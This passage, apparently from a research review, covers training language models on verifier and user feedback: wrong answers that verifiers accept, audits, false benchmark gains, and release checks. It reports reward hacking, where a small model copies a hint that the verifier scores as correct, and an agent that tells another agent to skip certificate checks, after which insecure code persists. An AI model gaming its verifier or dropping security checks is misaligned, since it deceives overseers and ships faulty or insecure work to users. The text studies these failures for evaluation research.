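- Wrong answers that the verifier accepts contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so the more there are, the more training favours them.
- The changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones may help the accepted wrong answers even more. For example, training might reward a confident style that they share.

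The second effect can also work against the wrong answers. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start of a simplified simulation, correctness rose throughout. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell from the start.

#### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can detect the wrong answers the verifier accepted from the training record alone, even if it includes every answer, score and weight update. The verifier would have given the same scores if all the accepted answers had been right, so the record would look the same. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce the errors without also reducing right answers. A developer who reads a few accepted answers may spot the problem quickly, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the record.

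Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit. They use audits to lower the probability of accepted answers that turn out to be wrong, and they adjust each update so it doesn't slow the rise in total acceptance. Since accepted answers are either right or wrong, any probability taken from the wrong ones then goes to the right ones.

The test used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

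| Training | Accepted answers audited | Right answers on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | None | 2.2% |
| Verifier and audits | 25% | 95.2% |
| Verifier and audits | 100% | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, so the training looked like a complete success.

Auditing a quarter of the answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. But at that rate, a service with a million accepted answers a day would have to audit 250,000, and Moya and colleagues didn't test smaller shares. The audits were also always right, and they had only one, obvious trick to discourage. Correcting one habit takes little information, because the same correction applies to every problem. Correcting thousands of separate errors about tax rules would take much more, because learning that one answer is wrong is little help in judging the others.

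### Has the model improved at all?

Judging a self-training method also requires an outside measure of whether it worked, and a reliable one is hard to get. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested the same untrained Qwen3-8B twice on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the first test, it failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 problems. In the second, it solved seven of those problems at least once. By a measure that other researchers use, the untrained model had learned to solve 28% of the problems it couldn't solve before.

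This was luck, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts. About one in five such problems will therefore look newly solved even if the model hasn't changed. Requiring two successes instead of one reduced the false gains, but they still averaged 5.8% over 110 comparisons between tests of the untrained model.

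Xu and colleagues combined 11 tests of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen after training. This method found no improvements when they applied it to the untrained model. They then compared several ways of training, looking separately at 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

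| Source of the training examples | Change in accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, selected by majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Model's own answers, selected by correctness (one run) | +1.8 | 2 |
| Correct answers from a stronger model (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The method in the middle row used an external judge but did little better than voting. A possible reason is that a judge's verdict only shows whether an answer is right. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, almost every verdict is "wrong", and a verdict supplies about 0.01 bits of information on average. A stronger model's solution also shows how to solve the problem. However, this was a short experiment on one model, and other researchers have trained on correct answers for much longer. On the ten problems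 that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between training on the stronger model's answers and voting could have been due to chance.

An average gain can also hide losses on individual problems. On a set of 1,163 problems chosen because the model could solve them only some of the time, selecting by correctness raised accuracy by 5.6 points. But the model also stopped reliably solving 106 problems that it had solved before, compared with about eight for the untrained model, whose losses were noise. A company could measure this kind of noise in a live product by running a test that gives both groups of users the same model.

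### Checks during training and checks before release

The main methods for learning from conversations all rely on some check besides the users. They differ in whether that check affects the model's weights or only measures the result.

| Method | Outside check during training | Outside check after training |
|---|---|---|
| RLHI | A separate reward model filters the rewritten answers | Benchmarks and human comparisons |
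| SDPO | None | Benchmarks |
| OpenClaw-RL | A judging model interprets each reply | Scores from simulated users |
| WILDREWARD | A labelling model reads the replies and corrects unfair complaints about refusals | Benchmarks, some with fixed answers |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Other reward signals alongside users' ratings | Automatic tests, expert testers and an A/B test |
| Cursor's Composer | Partly what happens to the code | Benchmarks before each release |
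| JD.com's shopping assistant | Purchases | Later choices in other logs, and a language model's verdicts |

Many of these checks, including the reward models and the A/B test, fall short of an external judge.

A check during training can correct individual answers, but training then rewards the model for exploiting the check's errors. A check before release doesn't create that incentive, but it only passes or fails a whole version, without showing which lesson was bad. If a developer keeps retraining until a version passes, the release check gradually becomes part of the training. In the Atari experiments, being able to reject a bad version mattered more than keeping the test secret.

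Frequent releases can also let small losses add up unnoticed. Suppose a test can detect only drops of one point or more, and each update lowers the true score by 0.1 points. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, every update passes, but the score is ten points lower after 100 updates. At one update every five hours, that would take about three weeks. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well would reveal the decline.

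The training signal can't replace these checks. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the model's majority votes rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the model collapsed into endless repetition. A later check doesn't necessarily undo the damage either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent wrote instructions for another. Some test tasks used websites with untrusted security certificates, so the first agent told the second to skip certificate checks. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more training on tasks without the problem.

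### What can judge advice?

If someone asks whether to quit their job, a program can't check the recommendation, but it can check other parts of the answer, such as the notice period, the tax due on a final payment and how many months their savings would last. An external judge could score only those parts, but training might then favour answers full of checkable facts over answers that help the person decide.

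Outcomes can also provide external feedback, for example when users rate advice after seeing its consequences. He et al. describe another source, existing unlabelled text. Some methods reward a model for correctly predicting how a text continues, which the model can't influence. A developer might similarly reward a model for correctly predicting how documented career changes turned out. This would test its knowledge of likely consequences, although good advice also depends on what the person wants.

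For the rest, the judge will probably have to be someone other than the user who asked, or a model trained on such people's judgements. The result about repeated filtering also applies here, since a model trained long enough on one adviser's verdicts will tend to give that adviser's advice. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that complex domains may have no single true model to aim for, so choosing the judge is partly a decision about what good advice is.

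Developers can at least measure how a cheap automatic judge compares with careful people. Suppose experienced advisers identify 100 good answers and 100 poor ones, and the automatic judge passes 70 of the good ones and 35 of the poor ones. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, the judge could handle an error rate of up to 67% in the model's answers. This test takes only 200 careful judgements, but the advisers would have to repeat it as the model's answers change.
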